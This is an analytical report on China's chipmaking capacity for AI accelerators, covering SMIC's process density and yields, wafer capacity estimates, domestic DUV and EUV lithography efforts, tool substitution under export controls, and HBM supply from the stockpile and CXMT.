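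Whether N+3 is a "7 nm" or a "5 nm" process depends on what one measures. Its lowest wiring layer has a tighter pitch than that of Intel's current laptop chips, which are made on 18A, a process whose name suggests 1.8 nm. Judged by that layer alone, SMIC could rank ahead of Intel, but STEEL Team and colleagues call the comparison cherry-picked. Huawei's own counting method gives 155 million transistors per square millimetre for its 2025 phone chip. Epoch AI calls N+3 a 7 nm node in one place and groups it with "5–7 nm-class" processes in another.

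Judged by density, SMIC's N+3 is better described as 7 nm-class than 5 nm-class. STEEL Team and colleagues project that N+4 will be about as dense as TSMC's N5, but N+3 is only about a fifth of the way from N6 to that density. TechInsights also finds N+3 significantly less scaled than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. The 5 nm label would be fair for N+4 if it arrives as projected.

Transistor density is a poor guide to power use. Apple's low-power phone core has 20% higher integer performance than the fastest core in Huawei's Kirin 9030, while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5. Apple has better core designs as well as a newer TSMC process, so SMIC's manufacturing accounts for only part of that gap.

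To reach N+4, SMIC would have to shrink the cell height by about 13% and the gate pitch by 5%. At those dimensions, the third wiring layer would need a pitch of about 35 nm and would move from double to quadruple patterning. The second layer would probably need quadruple patterning too, unless SMIC accepted less flexible wiring. STEEL Team and colleagues consider each change plausible but expect the full set of changes to be harder than the step from N+2 to N+3. Epoch AI expects Huawei's accelerators to move to N+4 in late 2028. After N+4, SMIC could gain some density by moving power wiring to the back of the wafer, and Huawei plans to stack layers of logic, a technique it calls LogicFolding.

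### Yield and the size of the die

Yield matters more for accelerators than for phone processors because their dies are larger. If defects fall on a wafer at random and any one of them ruins a die, the share of working dies is

Y = exp(−D × A),

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI works through the example of a 137 mm² phone processor, Huawei's Kirin 9020, and assumes a yield of 70%. Then 0.70 = exp(−1.37 × D), so D is about 0.26. The table applies this rate to larger dies. The number of dies per wafer comes from a standard approximation for a 300 mm wafer that leaves out incomplete dies at the edge.

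| Die | Area | Yield | Dies per wafer | Good dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone processor | 137 mm² | 70% | 459 | 321 |
| Ascend 950 logic die | About 400 mm² | 35% | 143 | 50 |
| Ascend 910C logic die | 665 mm² | 18% | 80 | 14 |
| Near the maximum size | 800 mm² | 12% | 65 | 8 |

Both Ascend chips use two logic dies each, so at this defect rate one wafer would supply enough dies for 25 Ascend 950s or seven 910Cs. The 950's smaller dies also give about twice as much working silicon per wafer, which is probably why Huawei chose them.

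The defect rate is illustrative, since it rests on Epoch AI's assumption about the phone chip. The formula also somewhat underestimates the yield of large dies, because real defects tend to cluster, which leaves more dies untouched, and because a designer can switch off a damaged core and sell the rest of the chip. Still, outside analysts agree that SMIC's yields are low. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, call them poor and attribute this to an immature process, export controls and the size of the dies.

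If SMIC halved the defect rate in this example, the yield of a 665 mm² die would rise from 18% to 42%, and each wafer would supply 34 good dies instead of 14. This would increase output more than doubling the number of wafers would, and it would require no new lithography machines.

### How many advanced wafers SMIC can make

SMIC reports its total capacity but does not break it down by node. In the third quarter of 2026 it could process the equivalent of 1.117 million 8-inch wafers a month, according to *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). By area, that equals nearly 500,000 of the 300 mm (12-inch) wafers on which SMIC makes advanced chips. The factories ran at 97.3% of capacity, and revenue rose 34% from a year earlier to $3.19 billion.

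These results are weak evidence about accelerators. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, credited AI-related chips for the better-than-expected revenue, but his examples were BCD chips (used for power management), speciality memory and controllers (Ma, 2026, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). Factories can make all of these on older nodes.

Only outside estimates are available for SMIC's advanced-node capacity. Patel and colleagues, also at SemiAnalysis, estimate that its capacity at 7 nm and below was 45,000 wafer starts per month at the end of 2025 and will rise to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They call these estimates conservative, citing the large stock of foreign tools that SMIC built up before each new round of controls. The 2026 figure would be about 12% of SMIC's total capacity.

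Tom's Hardware reports a goal of 100,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and 5 nm within two years, and 500,000 by 2030. It describes the first target as a fivefold increase, which implies a starting point of 20,000. That is less than half of SemiAnalysis's figure for the end of 2025, so estimates of current capacity may be off by a factor of two.

The growth rate SemiAnalysis gives for SMIC looks feasible based on SMIC's published totals. Going from 45,000 to 60,000 wafers a month in a year means adding fewer than 4,000 wafers a month each quarter. In the third quarter, SMIC added the equivalent of about 9,000 12-inch wafers a month across all nodes. Growth may be harder to sustain in 2027. Zhao said some equipment now takes more than 24 months to arrive (Pan and Baptista, 2026, *SMIC says AI chip supply chain will remain tight through 2027*).

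The bank JPMorgan is more cautious and counts finished dies instead of wafers. It puts Huawei's supply from Chinese factories at 600,000 to 650,000 dies of about 700 mm² in 2025 and 800,000 to 850,000 in 2026, according to 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*. It expects Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, to get 300,000 to 350,000 in 2026. For 2025, Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies for a million two-die 910Cs and almost half a million single-die 910Bs. That is about 2.5 million dies, four times JPMorgan's estimate for Huawei that year.

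The gap could exist without any disagreement over capacity. At the illustrative defect rate, a wafer yields about 12 good 700 mm² dies, so JPMorgan's 2026 figures for Huawei and Cambricon together require about 8,000 wafers a month. SMIC could have capacity for 60,000 a month and still make no more of these dies than JPMorgan expects if it used most of the wafers for other chips or had worse yields. Patel and colleagues themselves wrote in 2025 that SMIC gave Ascend a fairly small share of its wafers because phone processors made better business sense.

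JPMorgan also estimates that SMIC needs about six months to process a wafer and another two for packaging and assembly. TSMC takes four to five months in total, with about three for the wafer and one to two for packaging. Tom's Hardware compares SMIC's full eight months with only the three months TSMC spends on the wafer. Multi-patterning cannot explain the whole difference, since TSMC made its original N7 chips without EUV and still took only 90 to 100 days. 3DTested suggests that SMIC may have too few of the better lithography machines, or slower tools and less automation.

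A long production cycle slows learning, because engineers who change an early step may wait months to see the effect on finished chips. It also delays any response to demand. A wafer that SMIC starts in December 2026 will not become a finished accelerator until about August 2027. Once the production line is full, however, a long cycle does not by itself reduce monthly output.

Analysts disagree on whether wafers or memory limit China's accelerator output. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues forecast that HBM would replace SMIC as the bottleneck for Ascend by the end of that year. They estimated that Huawei would need no more than 20,000 wafers a month to make millions of dies. This is consistent with a yield of 14 good dies per wafer, at which 20,000 wafers a month would produce 3.4 million 910C dies a year. But in July 2026 Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers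 chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, identified SMIC's 7 nm-class capacity as a more immediate constraint than chip design.

Both accounts can be right, because memory may limit Huawei while smaller designers struggle to get any wafers. Epoch AI estimates that half of the Ascend chips Huawei makes in 2026 use memory other than HBM. The more of these chips Huawei orders, the more its output depends on SMIC's wafers.

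### Advanced lines at Huawei and Hua Hong

Huawei is building its own factories. Patel and colleagues estimate that it spent $7.3 billion on chip-making equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. Some of the tools went to factories and others to engineers who take them apart to copy them. Tom's Hardware counts two dedicated plants, whose ownership is unclear, and reports that at full operation they could exceed the current output of comparable lines at SMIC. These are projections based on spending and construction. In 2025, 3DTested doubted that Huawei's own factory was good enough for data-centre chips, and no teardown has yet shown that an Ascend die came from a Huawei factory.

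Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry group, is further along. Its subsidiary Huali is preparing a 7 nm process at its Fab 6 in Shanghai, four people familiar with the matter told Reuters, in a report carried by Dawn as *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive* (2026). Three of them said Huawei was collaborating on it. Biren, a Chinese designer that lost access to TSMC in 2023, was using the line for a prototype. Huali planned to reach a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. In August, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) still described SMIC as China's only 7 nm-class foundry.

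At SMIC's illustrative defect rate, even 3,000 wafers a month would supply about 500,000 working dies of 665 mm² a year, not far below JPMorgan's estimate of everything Huawei got from Chinese factories in 2025. A new line would probably start with lower yields, but Huali may not have to learn the process from scratch. STEEL Team and colleagues say that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to Huali on government orders, and they argue that sanctions aimed at SMIC alone become less effective as this knowledge spreads.

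Huali still needs immersion lithography machines. It may already have some, since Fab 6 makes 28 nm and 22 nm chips, which normally require them. In May 2026 DIGITIMES reported that the Commerce Department had sent "is-informed" letters to several large toolmakers, aimed at Hua Hong's 7 nm lines. Such a letter lets BIS impose a licence requirement on a particular company's exports without first publishing a new rule.

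## China's own lithography machines and other chip tools

China has worked on its own lithography machines since at least 2002, when Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) started with state backing. SMEE's most advanced product on sale is still a dry machine for 90 nm chips, and it has sold very few. ASML holds an estimated 98.7% of the world market for immersion machines. In 2026 a different Chinese company began series production of immersion machines.

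### The immersion machines from Shanghai

The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* first reported on 27 July 2026 that a state-backed company in Shanghai planned to build about five immersion lithography machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027. SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT were to receive the first ones. Reuters then identified the manufacturer as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, citing a single unnamed source (*China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*, carried by The Straits Times, 2026). On 30 July, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had already delivered its first five machines.

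Aishengna was founded in August 2023 and has registered capital of 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) from two state-owned shareholders. The company has no website and has published nothing about its work. According to Reuters' source, it took in engineering teams from two older companies, SMEE and Yuliangsheng.

SMEE has two decades of experience assembling whole machines but a poor record with immersion. It announced a 28 nm-capable immersion machine in 2023 and never deployed it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. Yuliangsheng started in Shanghai in 2022 as a spin-off of SiCarrier, a toolmaker that reportedly has close ties to Huawei, though Huawei denies any affiliation. SMIC has been testing a Yuliangsheng immersion machine, code-named Mount Everest, since September 2025.

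Aishengna and Yuliangsheng share an address, so Aishengna probably manufactures a design that Yuliangsheng's engineers began. Nobody has confirmed that the two companies' machines are the same. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, the Financial Times still credited Yuliangsheng in September 2026 with co-developing the machine under test at SMIC, and reported that Huawei was testing it on its own lines.

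Huawei also invests in the companies that supply lithography parts and helps them get their machines into factories. Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, compares its role to project management. Chipmakers have to risk wafers to try out a new machine, and those in China had been unwilling to do so. In 2023 a Chinese semiconductor executive told the Financial Times that no chipmaker had ever dared to use a domestic lithography machine in production.

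### What validation has to show

The Chinese machine reportedly prints 28 nm chips with single exposures and could reach 7 nm with multi-patterning. By August 2026, nobody had shown the machine in public or released figures for its overlay and throughput.

A machine's overlay limits which layers it can print. SMIC's finest lines allow an overlay error of at most 8 nm, and American rules single out immersion machines with an overlay of 2.4 nm or better. The only recent Chinese figure is much worse, at 15 nm, for a krypton-fluoride machine that SMEE won a government contract to supply in December 2025. That is the overlay SMEE was prepared to guarantee, but it is weak evidence about Aishengna's machine because krypton-fluoride machines are a coarser type used for less demanding layers.

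A factory can start by using a domestic machine on its easier layers. The middle wiring layers of SMIC's N+3 process, for example, need only a single exposure. If a domestic machine could print those reliably, SMIC could keep its ASML machines for the layers that need quadruple patterning. The new machine would still have to align its patterns with those an ASML machine had printed underneath, and the two makers' lenses distort images differently.

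Throughput and uptime determine how many wafers a machine adds. ASML's best immersion machines process 330 wafers an hour. The Chinese machine is presumably slower and will break down more often, but even a mediocre machine could matter for AI chips. Suppose Aishengna's machines run at half the speed of the earlier example, in which each machine processed 3,000 wafers a month at 60 exposures per wafer, and stand idle 40% of the time. Twenty of them would still process 18,000 wafers a month, close to the 20,000 that SemiAnalysis thought would cover Huawei's accelerators.

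The usual comparison, with the 130 or so immersion machines that ASML ships in a year, is a fair measure of Aishengna as a commercial rival. It is a little misleading as a measure of accelerator supply, because China's accelerators need only a small part of the world's lithography capacity. The calculation assumes that overlay is good enough for 7 nm work and that all 20 machines go to logic factories, but at least some will go to CXMT.

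Validation takes time because overlay, speed and reliability must all hold up over thousands of wafers, as JPMorgan analysts pointed out the day after the first report. Engineers run test wafers, compare the yield with that of an established machine, and trace each defect to the lithography or to another step. Tracing defects is harder in a factory whose yields are already low. ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) estimates that qualifying one machine on a working line takes months. Yuliangsheng's machine had been at SMIC for almost a year by then, and SMIC was aiming to use it in production from 2027.

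Aishengna still gets some critical parts from Japan. Late deliveries from suppliers limited output in 2026. The Financial Times found that the projection lenses in the Yuliangsheng machine are from the German company Zeiss, although Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. If so, the lenses reached Shanghai some other way, perhaps from dismantled ASML machines. That source might provide enough lenses for three prototypes, but is unlikely to provide enough for 20 machines a year.

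China is also weak in photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Chinese suppliers hold less than 1% of the market for the type that immersion machines use, according to James (2026), in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*. Even if all of a factory's machines were Chinese, it would still need photoresist from Japan.

### Did the July news refute the forecast?

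A month before the news, AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, written with the publication The Substrate, predicted that Chinese immersion machines capable of 7 nm production would enter large-scale commercial use in the mid-2030s. The forecast starts from the year in which China reached an early stage of development and adds the time that ASML or the whole industry needed to get from that stage to 7 nm.

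| Stage China reached | Interval in ASML's or the industry's history | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| SMEE begins work, 2002 | First DUV research machine (1988) to TSMC's 7 nm production (2018), 30 years | 2032 |
| SMEE's first krypton-fluoride machine, 2011 | ASML's first such machine (1991) to 2018, 27 years | 2038 |
| Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025, judged equal to ASML's machines of 2007 | 2007 to ASML's 7 nm-capable NXT:1980Di (2015), 8 years | 2033 |
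| The same prototype | 2007 to TSMC's 7 nm production (2018), 11 years | 2036 |

These are starting points, and the forecast lists reasons to adjust them in both directions. China knows which approaches worked for ASML, can hire ASML's former employees and take apart its machines, and has more state funding. But China's suppliers are less experienced, and its chipmakers can teach a toolmaker less than TSMC could.

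On one reading, the July news shows that the forecast was too slow. Series production had begun only weeks after the forecast said that any date in the 2020s would require strong justification. The Chinese machine may also be more advanced than the forecast assumed. The Financial Times compared it with ASML's NXT:1950i, which the forecast dates to 2009. Counting from 2009 instead of 2007 shortens the last two intervals to six and nine years and moves the results to 2031 and 2034.

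China may be able to go from a new lithography machine to 7 nm production faster than TSMC did. TSMC started 7 nm production three years after ASML introduced the NXT:1980Di, because it also had to develop the process. SMIC already runs a 7 nm process on ASML machines, so it only has to fit a new machine into that process.

On the other reading, the news is about five machines under test, while the forecast is about large-scale commercial use. Nobody has reported a 7 nm chip from one of the five machines. The forecast's milestone deliberately excludes early deliveries, since a machine can work for years before factories make money with it. ASML had EUV machines that could be called pre-commercial from 2006, but chipmakers didn't begin commercial production with EUV until 2019.

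The second reading is correct on the wording, and the July news does not refute the forecast, but it makes the early end of the range more likely. UBS analysts expect high-volume production of Chinese immersion machines in two to five years, or 2028 to 2031, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). Their milestone is easier to reach because it does not require the machines to make 7 nm chips. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV machines by 2030. If Aishengna delivers close to 20 machines in 2027 and SMIC puts some of them on its 7 nm lines, the mid-2030s will look too late, but the forecast will look about right if the machines are still being validated throughout 2027.

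### The EUV prototype in Shenzhen

In December 2025 Reuters reported that China had built a prototype EUV machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. The machine was finished in early 2025 and fills nearly an entire factory floor. At the time of the report, it generated EUV light but had not produced a working chip. More than 3,000 researchers reportedly work on the programme, with Huawei coordinating and SMEE assembling the system.

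The prototype's builders relied heavily on ASML's work. They used parts from older ASML machines and bought other parts second-hand through intermediaries. About 100 recent graduates take components apart and reassemble them, and they get bonuses when they succeed. People in the project told Reuters that the prototype would have been nearly impossible without former ASML employees. The government wants the machine to produce chips by 2028, but Reuters' sources thought 2030 was more realistic.

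Source power is one of three main obstacles. In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex presented an EUV source that produces just over 15 watts and, the company says, uses 90% domestic parts. ASML was already using 250-watt sources in 2018 (HardverFokusz.hu, *Kínai EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be*, 2026), and its production sources now deliver about 600 watts. Each spot on the wafer needs a fixed dose of light, so exposure takes longer at lower power. A wafer that needs 10 seconds of exposure at 600 watts would need almost seven minutes at 15.

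Langdao's EUV light source works on the same principle as ASML's. EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* lists a 1,000-watt drive laser among the company's specifications. At the prototype's ratio of EUV output to laser input, 1.5%, producing 600 watts of EUV light would take a 40-kilowatt laser. A higher ratio would reduce the laser power needed. A Chinese group under Lin Nan, who worked at ASML from 2015 to 2021, has converted 3.42% of laser energy into usable EUV light, compared with the roughly 5.5% that Tom's Hardware gives as the commercial requirement.

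A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts with a source that combines a laser with an electrical discharge, a different method from Langdao's. That is a sixth of ASML's level but much more powerful than Langdao's source, which made the news in October.

The mirrors are the second obstacle. They consist of many alternating layers, each a few nanometres thick, and even the best reflect only about 70% of EUV light. Less than 3% is left after ten reflections (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028), so slightly worse mirrors greatly reduce the light that gets through. At 65% reflectivity only 1.3% would remain, and the source would have to be twice as powerful to compensate. ASML owns 24.9% of the Zeiss subsidiary that makes its mirrors, and the subsidiary works only for ASML. China can buy an old mirror second-hand, but it cannot equip a production line that way.

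The third is running time. Langdao lists more than 100 hours of continuous operation, or about four days, while chip factories run their machines around the clock for months. Even in an ASML source, stray tin gradually coats the mirror that collects the light. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, names power and long-term stability as the main engineering problems and puts mass production of the source three to five years away. Even then, the source would be only one component of a lithography machine, a distinction also made in Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*.

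Korean specialists are sceptical of China's announcements. Ahn Jin-ho, who works on EUV at Hanyang University, thinks China may be publicising prototypes to persuade the United States and its allies that restrictions are pointless (Jo, 2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*). He adds that China announced an argon-fluoride machine some years ago and that he has yet to hear of it in mass production. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University points to the pressure on state-funded projects to show results. Neither motive explains the Shenzhen prototype, which the project kept secret until Reuters found out about it.

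UBS considers a Chinese EUV machine unlikely within a decade. AI Futures Project's method gives 2037 to 2039 when it starts from the Shenzhen prototype and 2038 to 2044 when it starts from the beginning of China's EUV effort. These forecasts are for machines in commercial use, so a first chip in 2030 would not contradict them. A Tsinghua University group wants to generate EUV light with a particle accelerator 100 to 150 metres in circumference instead of a plasma source, but so far this is an academic project.

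### Etching, deposition and inspection

China's toolmakers have done much better outside lithography. According to China's semiconductor industry association, domestic companies accounted for 35% of Chinese chip factories' equipment purchases in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier and above the government's 30% target. The share varies widely by type of tool.

| Type of tool | Domestic share of Chinese purchases, 2025 |
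|---|---|
| Etching and thin-film deposition | More than 40% |
| Metrology | 25% |
| Lithography | 18%, mostly for older chips and packaging |

Naura, the largest of these companies, makes etching and deposition tools, among others. It ranked fifth in the world by 2025 sales, ahead of KLA. Its revenue in the first nine months of that year was 27.1 billion yuan, more than four times its revenue for all of 2020, and its order backlog runs into 2027. It has also begun to develop lithography machines. AMEC, which specialises in etching, increased its revenue and profit by more than 30% in 2025. ACM Research, which specialises in cleaning tools, had sales of $901 million. Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* calls the tools from these three companies world-class.

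SiCarrier, Yuliangsheng's former parent, is a newer company with a broader range of tools. In March 2025, three months after BIS put it on the Entity List, it presented about 30 tools for etching, deposition, metrology and testing at a Shanghai trade fair. By September it reportedly had more than 10 billion yuan in orders.

In March 2026 a co-founder of SMIC and the heads of YMTC, Naura and the design-software company Empyrean jointly described China's chip tool industry as "small, fragmented, and weak" and asked for consolidation. Aishengna, which combined two rival lithography teams, is one example of such consolidation. The third phase of the Big Fund, the state's main semiconductor investment fund, has about $48 billion to spend and has made lithography a priority.

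Since the end of 2025, chipmakers adding capacity have reportedly had to buy at least half of their new equipment from domestic suppliers. Goldman Sachs expects spending on chip-making equipment in China to rise from $44 billion in 2026 to $61 billion in 2028. If the rule covered all of that spending, Chinese toolmakers would sell at least $30 billion of equipment in 2028. A factory can meet the quota with etching, deposition and cleaning tools and still import its lithography machines, so the rule is weakest where China depends most on foreign suppliers. It does give factory managers a reason to try domestic lithography machines they would otherwise have turned down.

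### Do controls speed up substitution?

ASML and other toolmakers argue that controls create a market for their Chinese competitors. The timing is consistent with this, as domestic companies' share of equipment purchases more than tripled in the three years after the October 2022 rules. The change is clearer at YMTC because American restrictions hit it directly. About half of its equipment came from American suppliers before 2022, and it is now moving towards factories equipped mainly with Chinese tools. In lithography, Aishengna started up a month before the Dutch licence requirement took effect, and SMIC began testing a domestic immersion machine only after it had lost unrestricted access to ASML's.

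Beijing wanted to replace foreign chip tools even before the export controls. SMEE is two decades old, and the industrial plan Made in China 2025 dates from 2015. American Affairs attributes the current pressure to use domestic tools mostly to competition with the United States in AI. But these causes overlap with the controls, because a government that could rely on foreign machines would have less reason to impose a 50% quota for domestic ones. Before 2022, Beijing had plans and subsidies but could not get chipmakers to buy Chinese tools.

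Comparing types of tool is a better way than comparing dates to test whether strict controls are enough to produce domestic substitutes. China has made the least progress in EUV, even though it has never been able to buy EUV machines. Domestic shares are highest in etching and deposition, where many foreign tools still need no licence. How hard a tool is to build explains this pattern better than how strictly governments control it.

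Export controls can also slow Chinese toolmakers down. These companies import components, and a lithography team learns by running its machine in a factory with good deposition and inspection tools, some of which the allies restrict. Aishengna depends on Japanese parts, so Japan could limit its production directly by restricting them.

Partial export controls have probably done the most to advance Chinese lithography relative to the harm they caused China. The roughly 180 DUV machines that China imported between 2021 and 2024 keep its factories running, while its government has a motive to fund a replacement and several years to develop one. But these machines have also reduced the pressure on SMIC to adopt domestic ones, because ASML machines, where available, give higher yield and throughput.

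The claim holds up well for etching, deposition and cleaning, where Chinese companies were close enough to take over once they had customers. In lithography, the controls have so far brought forward money, organisation and a factory willing to test machines, but it is too early to say whether they have brought forward a machine that can make accelerators. Even if they have, a control that moves the domestic machine from 2036 to 2031 would still limit SMIC's expansion until 2031. ASML would begin losing sales to competitors at about the same time, so a government considering a ban on immersion machines has to weigh several years of tighter supply in China against a stronger Chinese rival afterwards.

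## High-bandwidth memory: the stockpile and CXMT

Huawei built its accelerators with South Korean memory until American rules cut off the supply at the end of 2024. By then Chinese companies had stockpiled about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Huawei has used most of its share, and China's own memory makers are only starting to produce replacements.

### How an HBM stack is made

An HBM stack usually has eight or twelve DRAM dies on top of a base die, which passes data to and from the accelerator. Thin copper columns called through-silicon vias connect the dies.

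The factory etches deep, narrow holes into a DRAM wafer and fills them with copper. The holes in advanced stacks are at least ten times as deep as they are wide, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), and a mass-production machine etches more than 7 micrometres a minute. A hole 50 micrometres deep is therefore at most 5 micrometres wide and takes at most about seven minutes to etch.

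The copper vias are still buried, because the wafer is much thicker than the vias are deep. The factory glues the wafer to a carrier and grinds down its back until only about 50 micrometres remain. A second etch, called the "reveal" etch, removes a little more silicon to expose the ends of the vias. Grinding leaves the wafer slightly uneven, so the etching machine has to compensate for this. The factory then cuts the wafer into dies and stacks them, bonding each to the next with tiny solder bumps.

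The HBM3E generation accounts for most HBM revenue. Each stack has 1,024 data lines that carry up to 9.6 gigabits a second each, for a total of up to about 1.2 terabytes a second. A stack usually holds 24 gigabytes with eight dies or 36 gigabytes with twelve, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*.

Stacking multiplies losses. If each layer has a probability p of being added without a fault, a stack of n layers works with probability pⁿ:

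| Success rate per layer | 8 layers | 12 layers | 20 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 89% | 82% |
| 97% | 78% | 69% | 54% |
| 95% | 66% | 54% | 36% |

One bad layer can also ruin a stack of otherwise good dies, so manufacturers test the dies before stacking them. If only 30% of dies worked and nobody tested them, about one eight-layer stack in 15,000 would have no bad dies (0.3⁸).

### What the December 2024 rule barred

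BIS announced its control on HBM on 2 December 2024 and required companies to comply by 31 December. Covington's *US Department of Commerce strengthens export controls on advanced computing* (2024) explains that the threshold, 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, covered every HBM stack then in production. BIS also extended a foreign direct product rule to HBM, so the control applies to stacks that Samsung and SK Hynix make in South Korea.

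Applications to sell to Chinese companies face a presumption of denial. The licence requirement also depends on where the buyer has its headquarters, so a Chinese company cannot avoid it by taking delivery in a third country. Foreign companies that package chips in China can use a licence exception for memory below 3.3 gigabytes a second per square millimetre if the chip's designer buys the stacks directly and the finished product stays below the limits for accelerators. When the packaging plant belongs to a Chinese company, the exporter must count the stacks that come back and either resolve any discrepancy above 1% or report it to BIS.

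The rule also expanded the control list to include the machines that etch and reveal vias. On the same day, BIS applied its strictest rules on foreign-made tools to two smaller Chinese memory makers, SwaySure and JHICC, but not to CXMT, the company most likely to replace Korean HBM. Patel and colleagues call this omission a failure of the Biden administration.

The four weeks between the ban's announcement and its compliance date weakened it considerably. Patel and colleagues count 11.4 million stacks that Samsung supplied directly to China, 7 million of them shipped in those four weeks. Samsung had failed to win orders from Western accelerator makers and had memory to sell. Press reports had also given buyers months to prepare.

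### How far the stockpile goes

Epoch AI estimates how much of this memory Huawei had left at the start of 2026. It assumes that Huawei got 80% of the 13 million stacks and that 20% of accelerators fail in packaging, which wastes their memory. An Ascend 910B uses four stacks and a 910C uses eight.

| Item | Calculation | Stacks |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's share of the stockpile | 13 million × 0.8 | 10.4 million |
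| Used for 300,000 Ascend 910Bs | 300,000 × 4 ÷ 0.8 | 1.5 million |
| Used for 610,000 Ascend 910Cs | 610,000 × 8 ÷ 0.8 | 6.1 million |
| Left at the start of 2026 | 10.4 − 1.5 − 6.1 | 2.8 million |

With the same packaging losses, 2.8 million stacks are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs (2.8 million × 0.8 ÷ 8). This estimate is sensitive to the assumptions because it is a small difference between large numbers. If Huawei got 70% of the stockpile, its remaining stacks would be enough for only 150,000 chips. If it got 90%, they would be enough for 410,000. Changing the packaging yield by ten percentage points has the same effect.

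Patel and colleagues start from the same 13 million stacks but expected them to run out by the end of 2025. They estimate that the whole stockpile is enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, at eight stacks per chip and with no allowance for packaging losses. Their production figures are also higher, at 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. If all of those chips drew on the stockpile and packaging losses were 20%, the chips would have used at least 9.8 million stacks, almost all of Huawei's share. Epoch AI subtracts only the chips that Huawei made from late 2024 onwards, which accounts for most of the difference. By either estimate, little of this memory will be left after 2026.

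Smuggled HBM adds to the supply. Chinese chipmakers increasingly seek memory through unofficial channels, where it can cost several times the normal price, according to Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that smuggling in 2025 left Huawei with enough memory for about 150,000 more 910Cs in 2026, but it calls this estimate highly speculative and treats it as a scenario.

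### CXMT's first HBM

CXMT is the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker, with 10% of global revenue in the second quarter of 2026, but it has little experience with HBM. It began developing HBM3E in 2024 or earlier. At the end of August 2026, The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that the company was producing it in small quantities. Tom's Hardware reported that Alibaba's chip unit T-Head and the chip designer Cambricon were testing the memory and could use it in products in 2027.

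In October, two people familiar with the work told Reuters that CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese designers and expected to begin limited production within two months. They said only 20% to 30% of its output was usable, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix. In tests, the memory performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than its HBM3E, and CXMT's version will probably cost more. Samsung was already selling HBM4 by July. In late November, Downing still found no Chinese company making HBM in volume (*China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, 2026).

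HardverFokusz.hu's *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026) puts CXMT's yield at 30% for making the dies and 70% for the later steps, without naming a source for the split. Together these give an overall yield of 21%, at the bottom of Reuters' range. If the split is right, CXMT loses far more in making the DRAM than in stacking it. A 70% yield over eight layers means that about 96% of layers succeed, and at that rate 59% of twelve-layer stacks would work. Raising the overall yield from 25% to SK Hynix's 70% would nearly triple output from the same wafers.

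Epoch AI bases its forecast on SemiAnalysis's estimates of how many wafers CXMT will assign to HBM:

| End of year | HBM wafers a month | Share of CXMT's DRAM capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5,000 | – |
| 2026 | 30,000 | 8.6% |
| 2027 | 55,000 | 13.1% |
| 2028 | 100,000 | 20% |

Epoch AI expects Chinese-made HBM to supply about 240,000 Huawei accelerators in 2026, with four stacks each. A full year of production at the December 2026 rate would supply nearly a million, but production ramps up gradually during the year, and Epoch AI assumes that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished accelerator. Wafers that CXMT starts in December 2026 would therefore end up in accelerators finished in May 2027.

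The 240,000 accelerators contain 960,000 stacks. Patel and colleagues predicted in 2025 that CXMT would make about 2 million stacks in 2026, which is a similar forecast after allowing for packaging losses and other customers. Both forecasts look high after the October and November reports. CXMT is about to begin limited production of HBM3E, and with yields this low, it would need substantial output of an older generation to reach either figure.

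CXMT has enough DRAM wafers to expand HBM production much faster. The shares in the table imply a total capacity of about 350,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 and 500,000 at the end of 2028. But making more HBM would leave fewer wafers for ordinary DRAM, which is in short supply worldwide and has much better yields. On commercial grounds alone, CXMT would have good reason to wait, but the state has reasons to speed up the expansion, and the third phase of its Big Fund has invested $2 billion in the company.

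### The tools and the other entrants

To convert a DRAM line to HBM, CXMT needs machines for vias, thinning and stacking. Epoch AI's survey of stacking equipment shows that the controls cover only part of the process:

| Step | Main toolmakers | Export controls |
|---|---|---|
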